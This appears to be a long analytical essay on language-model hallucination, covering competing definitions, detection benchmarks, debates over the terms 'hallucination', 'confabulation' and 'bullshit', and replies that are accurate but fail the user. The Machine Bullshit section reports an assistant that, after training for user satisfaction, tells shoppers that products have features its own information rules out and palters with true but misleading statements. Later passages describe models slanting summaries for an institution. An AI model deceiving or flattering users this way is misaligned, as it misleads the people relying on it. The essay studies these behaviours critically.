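| Replies when someone asks repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model first names the wrong target for the cancer drug sotorasib, then the right one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
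| The model gives a different wrong birthday for Adam Kalai each time and never expresses doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The model gives the same wrong answer every time, however one words the question | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Other papers, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still use the older meaning. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the claim uses.

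### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because its answers don't disagree. Farquhar said so when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the research, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Others have been less careful. *HalluScan* (2026) describes low semantic entropy as suggesting that an answer has a factual basis. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes answers as more trustworthy when the samples agree and suggests using the method as a safety gate in clinics. If a model had learned the wrong dose of a drug, its answer could pass that gate every time.

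Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this problem is. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the answer a self-consistent error. They then compared how well several methods separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

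| Detection method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier using the model's hidden states | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier, plus one using a second model's hidden states | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy did about as well as chance at detecting errors that a model repeated (self-consistent errors). Results were similar for the other three models tested. Using a second model helped because different models seldom make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B did the same only 9.6% of the time.

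Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The comparison covered only models from 2024, so it doesn't establish what happens with current ones. If the pattern has continued, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and checking for disagreement will become less useful.

It is tempting to assume that a model repeats an error because it lacks the right information. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can also be wrong with high certainty when they do have it. Several of the same researchers then developed a scheme that treats knowledge and certainty as separate questions (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*):

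| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right information | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

All four are hallucinations in this scheme, because it defines hallucination as any factually incorrect output. "Certainty" is measured from the model's internal state, not from its wording. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that 9–43% of the errors the models made despite having the information were high-certainty.

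They also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates an answer. This reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the right information, but by less than 8% when it didn't. The result gives some support to the expectation that errors made despite accessible knowledge need a different remedy, and the method doesn't depend on Kim and colleagues' labels.

### Fourteen methods, tested again

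Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the questions once using three instructions that asked only for an answer, and once with an added fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

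The table shows results for methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. The first row of each half gives the share of questions the models failed to answer correctly at first. The correction rate is the share of detected errors that a method turned into correct answers.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No invitation to say "I don't know"** | | | |
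| Share of questions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of questions | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

These methods corrected nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supply external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, though they too had more success with semantic illusions. The detection results are less certain. Without the invitation, the detectors missed both types about equally often. With it, they missed half of the few confabulations that remained, but the standard deviation across methods was 33.5 percentage points.

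The type of uncertainty signal also mattered. Methods that check the model's wording for doubt were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that compare the meanings of several samples were best at correcting semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal state worked best on confabulations.

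Some of this may follow from the labels themselves. A confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix, so methods based on rewording would be expected to fail. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This shows that the labels can predict which corrections will work, but not that confabulations are a distinct kind of error, because questions that a model gets wrong under every condition are likely to be harder for any method.

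### What the labels leave out

Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean only that a reply expresses no doubt. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so it was uncertain by Yona and colleagues' standard. Each reply would still count as confident under Kim and colleagues' definition, because it looked definite. Their definition makes sense from the point of view of a reader, who sees one reply and can't compare it with the others.

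The labels are harder to defend from that point of view because they apply to questions, not individual replies. Suppose a model first answers "I don't know", then answers one of ten paraphrases correctly. Under the formal definition, this is a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the user received an honest abstention. Conversely, in the fado example, Model B told the user "Spain" without expressing doubt, but the question counts as expressed uncertainty because of the model's reply to a prompt the user never sent.

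The second problem affects the results. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations from 36% to 4%, but it didn't change their replies to the original question. Adding an instruction can't remove a semantic illusion, and only 2% of questions already counted as expressed uncertainty. If both schemes covered the same questions, at least 30 of the 32 percentage points under expressed uncertainty must therefore have come from questions previously classed as confabulations, all of which first received a confident error.

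This undermines one of the paper's main conclusions. Kim and colleagues found that detectors gave higher hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty than to either type of hallucination, and they treat this as a failure. Under the second scheme, however, the detectors were mostly scoring questions on which the model had confidently given a false answer, so a high score was appropriate. The same pattern appears without the invitation, but it is based on only 2% of the questions.

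The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the mismatch. Its written definition of a semantic illusion is a question the model first answers incorrectly, which might seem to exclude "I don't know", but its formula requires only that the first reply isn't correct. The appendix also describes the labels as practical diagnostics that depend on the variants tested, not permanent properties of a model. This explains why a label may change with more testing, but not why an honest reply should count as a hallucination. A better procedure would be to check whether the first reply expresses doubt and apply the rewording test only if it doesn't.

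The appendix also defines uncertainty more narrowly than the main text. The main text includes answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ...", while the appendix counts only an explicit refusal or a stated confidence score of zero. A model that answered "maybe Spain" with 20% confidence would therefore count as confidently wrong. Kim and colleagues found few such cases, because the models usually reported high confidence in their wrong answers and almost no confidence when they declined to answer. The rule would work poorly for a model that had learned to express partial doubt, as Yona and colleagues want models to do.

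## Objections to the word "hallucination"

The definitions above differ on which errors count as hallucinations, but they all use the word, which some researchers want to replace. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without an external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A chatbot that invents a 16:55 train from memory never looked at a departure board, so its error isn't one of perception. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) accepts the word as a metaphor but warns that it may mislead anyone who takes it too literally.

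Ji and colleagues explain why researchers chose the word "hallucination" despite such objections. A hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and invented text similarly seems to rest on a real source and is hard to recognize as invented at first glance. The comparison is slightly odd, since researchers say the model hallucinates but the text misleads the reader.

Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, objects that the word attributes intent, consciousness and understanding to a chatbot, and implies that it is normally rational but has lapsed (Northeastern University, *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*). He prefers "error", the word people use when an economic forecast turns out wrong. Mental vocabulary is hard to avoid, however. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) mentions the concern that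 "hallucination" treats a statistical phenomenon as a cognitive one, but also describes language models as a scaled-up version of fast human intuition.

### Confabulation and fabrication

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation" instead, in an everyday sense that covers the same errors as "hallucination". In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the word covers only errors that survive every rewording.

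*Confabulation* (2024) argues for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" because the new word doesn't imply that a model has senses, is less likely to stigmatise people with mental illness, and signals that there is no malicious intent. But "confabulation" also comes from psychiatry and still compares a program to a patient.

The medical meaning also suggests that the errors come from a gap in knowledge. That explanation fits the birthdays models invented for Adam Kalai quite well, but it is less suited to the errors Simhi and colleagues found, which models made with high certainty even though they had the right information.

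"Fabrication" avoids the medical associations. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which 40.46% preferred it. *AI Hallucinations* reviews several alternatives and objects that "confabulation" and "delusion" have the same connection to mental health as "hallucination". It favours "fact fabrication", which it presents as free of negative connotations.

*Confabulation* treats "fabrication" as the word that suggests malice, which seems closer to ordinary usage, since a scientist who fabricates data has committed fraud. "Fabrication" is also too narrow, because a model that repeats the common error that Edison invented the light bulb hasn't made anything up.

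### Bullshit in the philosophical sense

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", a term they took from a 1986 essay by Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading is bullshitting in this sense.

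Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, divide bullshit into two kinds. Hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind runs roughly as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
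2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design. Its developers built it to produce convincing, human-like text by predicting likely continuations, not to convey truths.
5. Either way, ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, so the output is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT's output bullshit because ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so the label covers true statements as well as false ones. One objection is that a rock is also indifferent to truth, yet we don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like claims about the world.

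Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more cautious about hard bullshit, which requires ChatGPT to have something like intentions. They argue that a process similar to artificial selection shaped the program, and that such processes can give a thing goals, as evolution gives a heart the function of pumping blood. On their account, ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, so it aims to pass as someone with beliefs and purposes, which misleads people about what it is doing. They acknowledge that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind. *Correction*, their published amendment to the paper, also refers to strong reasons to think that ChatGPT has no beliefs it intends to share.

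"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" partly because it implies that chatbots misperceive the world and that better inputs would help. The paper points out that connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a mathematical program, had improved its answers to simple questions only moderately. This evidence is now dated. In HalluWorld's gridworlds and software jobs, GPT-5.5 seldom misread information that was directly visible to it. This result weakens the claim that better inputs are a misguided remedy, but it doesn't refute the philosophical argument, because a bullshitter can be accurate.

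### Two replies about motive and truth

Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the charge has implausible implications even on its own terms. He gives two main reasons in a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*.

The first is mostly a dispute about how to read Frankfurt, so experiments on language models can't settle it. Routledge reads him as condemning people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth. If no such motive were required, an actor rehearsing a script would count as a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues can point to passages in which Frankfurt defines bullshit by indifference to truth alone, and to others that require an attempt to deceive.

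Second, Routledge argues that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass needle helps a walker find geographic north although it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence.

Hicks and colleagues had already granted that likely sentences may be true more often than chance, but they consider this compatible with indifference to truth, since good human bullshit also contains some truth. The disagreement is therefore over whether reliable accuracy counts as a concern for truth if it is a by-product of something else. It may help to look at what a model does when the convincing answer is false.

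### Whether every output is a hallucination

Nautilus' *When AI Hallucinates* (2023) instead extends the word to all output. In its main example, GPT-4 had to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The second half is the title of a different paper.

GPT-4 produced both halves by predicting the next piece of text, without checking either against the world. The essay concludes that it might be better to call everything GPT does a hallucination. Using the word only for mistakes suggests that the model works in a different, sounder way when it gets things right. Hicks and colleagues agree that false statements don't come from an abnormal process, but disagree about what to call them.

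This is a useful warning to anyone who expects engineers to find one broken part and replace it. But two outputs of the same process can differ in ways that matter. A weather model produces its good and bad forecasts by the same calculation, and people still need a word for the bad ones. If the 16:42 and the imaginary 16:55 are both called hallucinations, the traveller to Aldermere needs another word to distinguish the imaginary train from the real one.

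The claim also describes the process only coarsely. A model produces every reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, but the computation behind those predictions may differ depending on whether the model has the relevant information.

### Signals of what a model knows

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such a difference with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate patterns, some of which correspond to something a person can recognise. It found patterns that indicate whether the model has knowledge of a person or thing named in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening these patterns could make the model refuse to answer or invent information, which shows that the patterns affect the reply.

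The researchers found the patterns in a base model, but the same patterns influenced refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already produced. They also found signals of uncertainty about particular questions, which helped separate correct answers from mistaken ones.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in its Claude models. Claude appears to have internal circuits that make it decline to answer by default. When it has enough information, other activity suppresses these circuits and it answers. Some hallucinations occur when the circuits are suppressed by mistake, for example because Claude recognises a name but has little information about the person. Such a model might recognise Adam Kalai's name from his papers and give an incorrect birthday instead of declining to answer.

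These findings count against the idea that a model generates known facts and inventions in exactly the same way, but they don't show that it has a general detector of truth. Recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about its owner, and a false belief that is common in the training data may look as familiar as a true one. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a classifier using a model's hidden states was worse at detecting errors the model repeated.

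Hicks and colleagues could accept all this and reply that carrying information about the truth isn't the same as aiming at it. But their fourth premise, about design, is harder to defend for current systems, because post-training on mathematics and code now often rewards correct answers. The argument for hard bullshit assumes that selection can give a program the function of sounding human. If it can, then selection for correct answers should also be able to give a program the function of being correct, at least on those tasks.

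### An index of indifference

Training can also push a model the other way. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to measure indifference to truth. They compare a model's internal belief in a statement, *p*, with its explicit claim, *y*. They estimate *p* by giving the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability it assigns to the answer that the statement is true. The claim *y* is 1 if the model calls the statement true and 0 if it calls it false. The Bullshit Index is then:

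BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here, μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model calls true, μ₀ is the average for those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements the model calls true. The quantity *r* is a correlation between −1 and 1. In this invented example, three models have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims.

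| Internal belief that the statement is true | Sincere model | Indifferent model | Lying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | True | False |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | False | True |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| Correlation, *r* | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The lying model gets a low score because its claims still depend on its beliefs, though it claims the opposite of what it believes. This fits Frankfurt's account. A model that sincerely repeats a false belief also scores low, so the index separates honest mistakes from indifference, which a comparison with a reference can't do. However, the index is undefined for a model that calls every statement true, because such a model has no μ₀, even though it is about as indifferent as a model can be.

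Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to test how reinforcement learning aimed at immediate user satisfaction affects what an assistant claims. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has private information about the cheapest of three products. This information lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or omits it. There were 1,200 scenarios for each condition, and another language model judged what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the user that the product had the feature, before and after this training.

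| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that the product had the feature, even when the information it had ruled this out. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

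This is good evidence that a model can become more indifferent to truth, but it counts against the view that all language models are fully indifferent by nature. The index can't exceed 1, so if it rose by 0.285, it started no higher than about 0.72. The model's claims therefore depended to some extent on its internal probabilities before the training, and different training could presumably strengthen that connection.

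A critic may doubt that the answer to a multiple-choice question reveals a belief. Hicks and colleagues cite work questioning whether researchers can find beliefs inside language models at all. But the figures in the table don't depend on whether the model has beliefs. They compare the assistant's claims with the information it received, and the link between the two also weakened.

The size of the effect is less certain to carry over to current chatbots. The models were small, they date from 2023 and 2024, and their training rewarded how satisfied users were before they could find out whether the purchase was good.

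### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of text that they class as bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an adviser palters by saying that a fund has historically had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. "Hallucination" in the sense of a false statement doesn't cover paltering.

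All four became more common in the shop after training, by 26.8% to 57.8%. They increased by only about 8–10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind reduced the value of what users chose. Paltering (making true but selective statements) became much more harmful after training, with its coefficient moving from −0.49 to −0.89, while the coefficient for unverified claims barely changed (−0.58 to −0.53). After training, paltering did more harm than unverified claims in this experiment.

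The labels, however, are much less reliable than the index. When people judged which replies contained bullshit, their agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03–0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language model that did most of the labelling matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the majority view is a weaker standard when the judges disagree so much.

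### A label need not be a theory

Many researchers aware of these objections still use "hallucination". *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how people respond to warnings about false AI output, acknowledges that the term is debatable but keeps it because existing benchmarks use it. Kim and colleagues keep it as a general term and use subtypes to make distinctions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a user questionnaire, responds to the criticism by settling on one term and separating the phenomenon from the quantity the questionnaire measures.

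This defence is reasonable. Programmers call a software fault a "bug" without meaning an insect, and a researcher who defines "hallucination" as an unsupported claim isn't saying anything about perception. A new word would also make earlier work harder to find and compare. But the defence works only when the word is defined. Readers who see it without a definition may well rely on its ordinary associations, which differ from those of the alternative terms.

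| Word | Cause it suggests | Where it puts the blame | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Faulty perception | On the model, or on nobody | Better inputs |
| Confabulation | A gap in knowledge | On nobody | Supplying the missing information |
| Fabrication | Deliberate invention | On whoever invented the claim | Checking claims against sources |
| Bullshit | Indifference to truth | On the developer, or the person who passes the text on | Different training, or distrust of all output |
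| Error | None in particular | On nobody in particular | Measuring mistakes and allowing for them |

The evidence doesn't support any of the first four words as a description of what causes every false statement. Faulty perception poorly describes a chatbot that answers from memory, but it fits better when a model misreads a photograph or an agent overlooks a button. A gap in knowledge explains only some errors. Indifference to truth fits the assistant in the shop after its training, but it doesn't account for the internal signals that affect whether language models in general answer.

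None of the words reliably indicates who is to blame, either. Some critics worry that "hallucination" lets companies blame the model for its faulty outputs. When Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, the airline similarly argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The shop experiment also supports holding the people behind a model responsible, because the false claims multiplied after they chose to reward immediate satisfaction.

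The right remedy depends on the failure. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but the assistant in the shop already had the fact and needed different training. Routledge therefore prefers narrow terms, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who object to describing AI in human terms, have instead proposed the very broad "undesirable output". That term would cover the reply that sent a wheelchair user to the 17:05, but it would also cover the imaginary 16:55, which needs a different fix.

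## Accurate answers that still fail the user

A test that detects only false statements will pass an accurate reply that sends a wheelchair user to a platform she can't reach. An answer's usefulness depends on who is asking and why, as well as on whether it fits the facts.

A system can also avoid falsehoods by saying very little. A chatbot that answered every medical question with "People who feel unwell sometimes see a doctor" would never be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* makes the related criticism that research has described hallucination and its frequency more and more precisely, but has mostly not measured how users perceive it.

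These arguments show only that accuracy is an incomplete test. Some critics go further and argue that pursuing accuracy can itself do harm.

### The accuracy paradox

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen call this the "accuracy paradox". They object that regulators and companies treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. Li, Yi and Chen argue that this focus can hide some harms and create others, at three levels.

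The first level is whether the output deserves trust. A reply can mislead even when each part of it is accurate. People also check less as a system becomes more reliable, so they are more likely to miss the remaining errors. And an accurate answer doesn't show the model's reasoning or uncertainty, which a user needs to judge it.

The second level is the individual's ability to make up their own mind. A reply can steer someone through its tone, emphasis or order without saying anything false. Li, Yi and Chen call this the "not inaccurate" blind spot. They cite reports that ChatGPT suggested buying a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. The link worked, so checking the facts wouldn't have revealed the problem. Tests of single answers also can't show whether a model gradually adapts to the user's opinions over a long conversation.

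The third level is society. A system that infers people's backgrounds more accurately can also sort them into narrower groups, but equal treatment sometimes requires ignoring accurate facts about a person. Developers who want easily defended answers to contested questions may give millions of people the same mainstream view. People who rely on good answers may also get less practice reasoning for themselves.

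The argument about trust is the most direct of these, but it holds only if the share of unchecked answers grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, or if people start using the system for more serious decisions. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong, and users check half of all answers and catch every error they check. Then 5% of answers mislead someone. If users stop checking altogether, that share drops to 1% if the error rate falls to 1%, but rises to 6% if the error rate falls only to 6%.

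Several of the other arguments show that an accurate system can still be harmful, but not that accuracy causes the harm. For example, an advertisement in a chat about sushi would be just as manipulative if the system were less accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* also attributes to accuracy some effects of fluent, persuasive wording, which a developer can change without changing accuracy. The evidence better supports the paper's more modest conclusion that accuracy is "necessary, but insufficient".

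### Misalignment from the user's side

Designers usually call a system misaligned when it departs from the goals they set for it. Benhammou contrasts this with LaCroix and Bengio's 2020 argument that a system can do exactly what its creators intend and still work against its users' welfare. A shopping assistant that reliably sells people the most expensive product would be an example.

Her own account concerns what users do as well as what they receive. It has three parts:

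- **Intent:** users may spread false output by accident or on purpose.
- **Responsibility:** users may accept output without understanding what the system can do or how it reaches its answers.
- **Influence:** users' feedback can shape later models, including by rewarding flattery, and the text they generate can degrade new models that train on it.

This helps explain how users contribute to bad output, but it doesn't explain the 17:05 answer, because the woman who asked about trains did nothing wrong. Some of the people Benhammou surveyed came closer. One wrote that misalignment exists when a prompt doesn't produce "the output you are looking for", though even that doesn't quite fit the 17:05 answer, which looked right at first. Another described a gap between what the tool can do and what they expected of it. The survey had only 35 usable responses, mostly from highly educated people, so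 it can't show how common these views are.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Sorting maladapted outputs by what they fail to match is more useful. In the table below, the slide heading is a real example from educator Furze's *Problem Patterns in AI*, the sales summary is based on a case in BLOG@CACM's *Closing the Gap Between AI Output and Human Expectations*, and the other examples are invented.

| What the reply fails to match | What the user wants | What the reply contains |
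|---|---|---|
| The question asked | To pause a gym membership | Correct instructions for cancelling it |
| A stated constraint | A novel to finish on a two-hour flight | An accurate description of *Middlemarch* |
| An unstated circumstance | To stop a draught from a window in a flat that, unknown to the chatbot, the user rents | Instructions for replacing the window |
| The reader's level | To know why the sky is blue, at the age of ten | An equation for the scattering of light |
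| The wanted form or length | A slide headed "Assessment" | "Assessment: rethinking what we value and why it matters" |
| The purpose | A summary of sales that will help a manager spot problems | Correct averages, with no mention of the one branch whose sales collapsed |

By comparing the reply with the prompt, a tester can usually tell if the model answered the wrong question, broke a constraint or added an unwanted heading. Recognizing the other three failures often requires some knowledge of the person, which the model can sometimes get by asking.

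How much a mismatch matters also depends on where the text is used. Furze points out that generic phrasing doesn't matter in meeting notes but can be harmful on a company's blog.

### Telling the failures apart

The following procedure separates false statements from maladapted outputs:

1. List the claims in the reply, keeping any hedges.
2. Check each claim against a stated reference. If a claim is false or unsupported, record it.
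3. Whatever the result, ask whether the person could act on the answer as they intended. If not, identify what the reply failed to match.

The first two steps follow Liu and colleagues, except that they wouldn't count an unsupported claim as a hallucination. The third step applies even to replies that fail the second, because an answer with a false claim can still be useful.

Suppose a user is cooking for six on Saturday and wants a main course they can make the day before. One guest has coeliac disease and can't eat gluten, which barley contains.

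| Reply | Does it contain a false claim? | Can the user serve the dish as planned? |
|---|---|---|
| "Make a beef and barley stew. It serves six and keeps for two days in the fridge." | No | No |
| "Make a beef and barley stew. Barley is gluten-free." | Yes | No |
| "Make a chicken and potato casserole, without flour and with gluten-free stock. It serves six and keeps for two days in the fridge. Potatoes were first grown in Ireland." | Yes, they come from South America | Yes |

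Only the first reply is a maladapted output. The third would fail a strict factual test, but the dinner would be fine.

The last step of the procedure requires judgment. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, try to make this kind of judgment more systematic. A language model divides the request into separate requirements, sorts them into mandatory, important and optional, and checks whether the reply meets each one. The result is a score out of 10:

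Score = 10 × (weight of the requirements met ÷ weight of all requirements)

In Hao and colleagues' scheme, the subject and time are mandatory, quantities are important, and exclusions are optional. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The barley stew is a main course (3), can be made the day before (3), and serves six (2), but it isn't gluten-free (0 out of 1). It scores 10 × 8/9, or about 8.9, even though it would make a guest ill. Hao and colleagues also report how many replies score 10, which the stew would not. But an average score could hide the problem, so it is better to ask whether the reply works for the person's plan as a whole.

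It is also hard to decide whether to list claims that a reply only implies. Recommending the stew in answer to this request falsely implies that every guest can eat it. But almost any reply implies that it will help, so counting such implications would classify nearly every maladapted output as a false statement. It seems better to count only what a reply states or clearly takes for granted.

Factual errors are easy to miss in an answer that also ignores part of the request. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o includes Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal. They present this as a factually accurate answer that ignores "from Spain". Including Magellan was also a factual mistake, because he was killed in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition completed the voyage.

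### Whether to call these cases hallucinations

Some older taxonomies count a failure to follow instructions as a hallucination, and *HalluScan* gives it its own category. Hao and colleagues propose the term "intent hallucination" for replies that leave out part of a request or respond to something that wasn't in it. They argue that the model should answer the set of requirements in the request, *C*(*q*), but instead responds to a different set that it has made up, *Ĉ*(*q*), so the reply can be a hallucination even if everything in it is true.

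This is a good argument for the wider usage, because anyone can check a reply against the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* extends "hallucination" much further, to excessive praise, oversimplification and "consensus illusion", in which a reply gives one perspective and creates a false impression of broad agreement. It argues that the accuracy principle in EU data protection law may lead developers to work only on factual errors.

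Opponents reply that a broader definition of hallucination makes it harder to measure and hides different causes. Bang and colleagues kept factuality separate because different failures need different tests and remedies, and that reason applies here too. A fact-checker could catch "Barley is gluten-free" but would find nothing to correct in the first recommendation of the stew. Furze thinks calling padding or unrequested commentary a hallucination "stretches the word past usefulness".

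The objection about measurement is too strong for stated requirements, since Hao and colleagues built a test with 20,068 problems. It is more convincing for oversimplification or excessive praise, because judges would first have to agree on how much detail or praise was appropriate.

A broad definition can also make a test seem to cover more than it does. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as content that conflicts with real-world facts or user instructions. Its test, HaluCheck, contains altered facts, invented entities and mistakes by agents, such as misreading a search result. A model could do well on it and still fail to recognise a reply that was accurate but didn't suit the user.

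The definition of hallucination also affects the accuracy paradox. If hallucinations are false statements, accuracy is a sensible test for them, and flattery needs a different one. Counting flattery as hallucination makes accuracy too narrow a test by definition. Regulators may have good reason to care about both false statements and flattery, but they can name each separately in a rule.

### Hard cases

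Some replies are hard to classify even with the procedure, such as those that select or present true facts in a misleading way. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives a model three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. It asks for a neutral summary, then for another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. It compares which facts appear in each summary, how much space each fact gets, their order, whether the numbers are kept, and how the wording presents the facts. For example, "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes the cost sound small.

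A summary that omits a risk that would have changed the reader's decision is a maladapted output, because the reader can't make the informed choice they intended. The models seldom left out facts, but they more often put the favourable ones first and described them more favourably. This is harder to judge, because every summary has to put something first. The comparison shows that the institution's goal changed the summary, but not that the neutral version was fair. A reasonable test is whether the reader would probably decide differently after seeing all six facts in plain wording.

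A true answer can also leave a false assumption in place. Suppose a user with flu asks how often to take leftover amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and the chatbot replies that adults usually take it three times a day. The reply is generally true, but antibiotics don't work against flu. The output is maladapted because the user wants to get better, and a good reply would correct the assumption that amoxicillin will help instead of giving a dosing schedule. If the chatbot had written "For flu, take amoxicillin three times a day", it would have adopted the assumption and made a false claim.

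Hao and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to include it. The model invents a summary, which they call factually accurate. The sentences in it may well be true, but the reply still contains a false claim because the model presents them as a summary of an article it never received.

In other cases, what a user asks for conflicts with their interests. Suppose a man shares his plan for a café and asks only for encouragement. The reply praises the plan's real strengths but doesn't mention that the rent is higher than his expected income. It contains no false claim and does what he asked. Benhammou distinguishes explicit intentions, such as having the model follow an instruction, from implicit ones, such as not coming to harm, and in this example the two conflict.

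A model that ignored his request would be deciding what was good for him, which is hard to reconcile with the autonomy that Li, Yi and Chen want to protect. So it makes sense to judge the reply by his own aims, including unstated ones. If he is deciding whether to borrow money for the café, he presumably wants it to survive, so the reply should mention the rent and leave the decision to him. If he has already signed the lease, knows about the rent and is nervous about opening day, encouragement may be all he needs.

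## Whether false statements are inevitable

A language model may recommend a train that suits a user's plans but doesn't exist. Researchers disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate such errors. Some claim to have proved that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods unavoidable in a base model, and that these persist through later training because most tests reward guessing. They also argue that a finished system could still avoid them by declining to answer.

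They set out the theory in a 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version for the journal *Nature*, adds an experiment. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI, which benefits if people see hallucination as a fixable problem of incentives rather than a flaw in its products. This doesn't affect the proofs, but it is a reason to judge the claims about incentives separately.

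### Generating text and judging it

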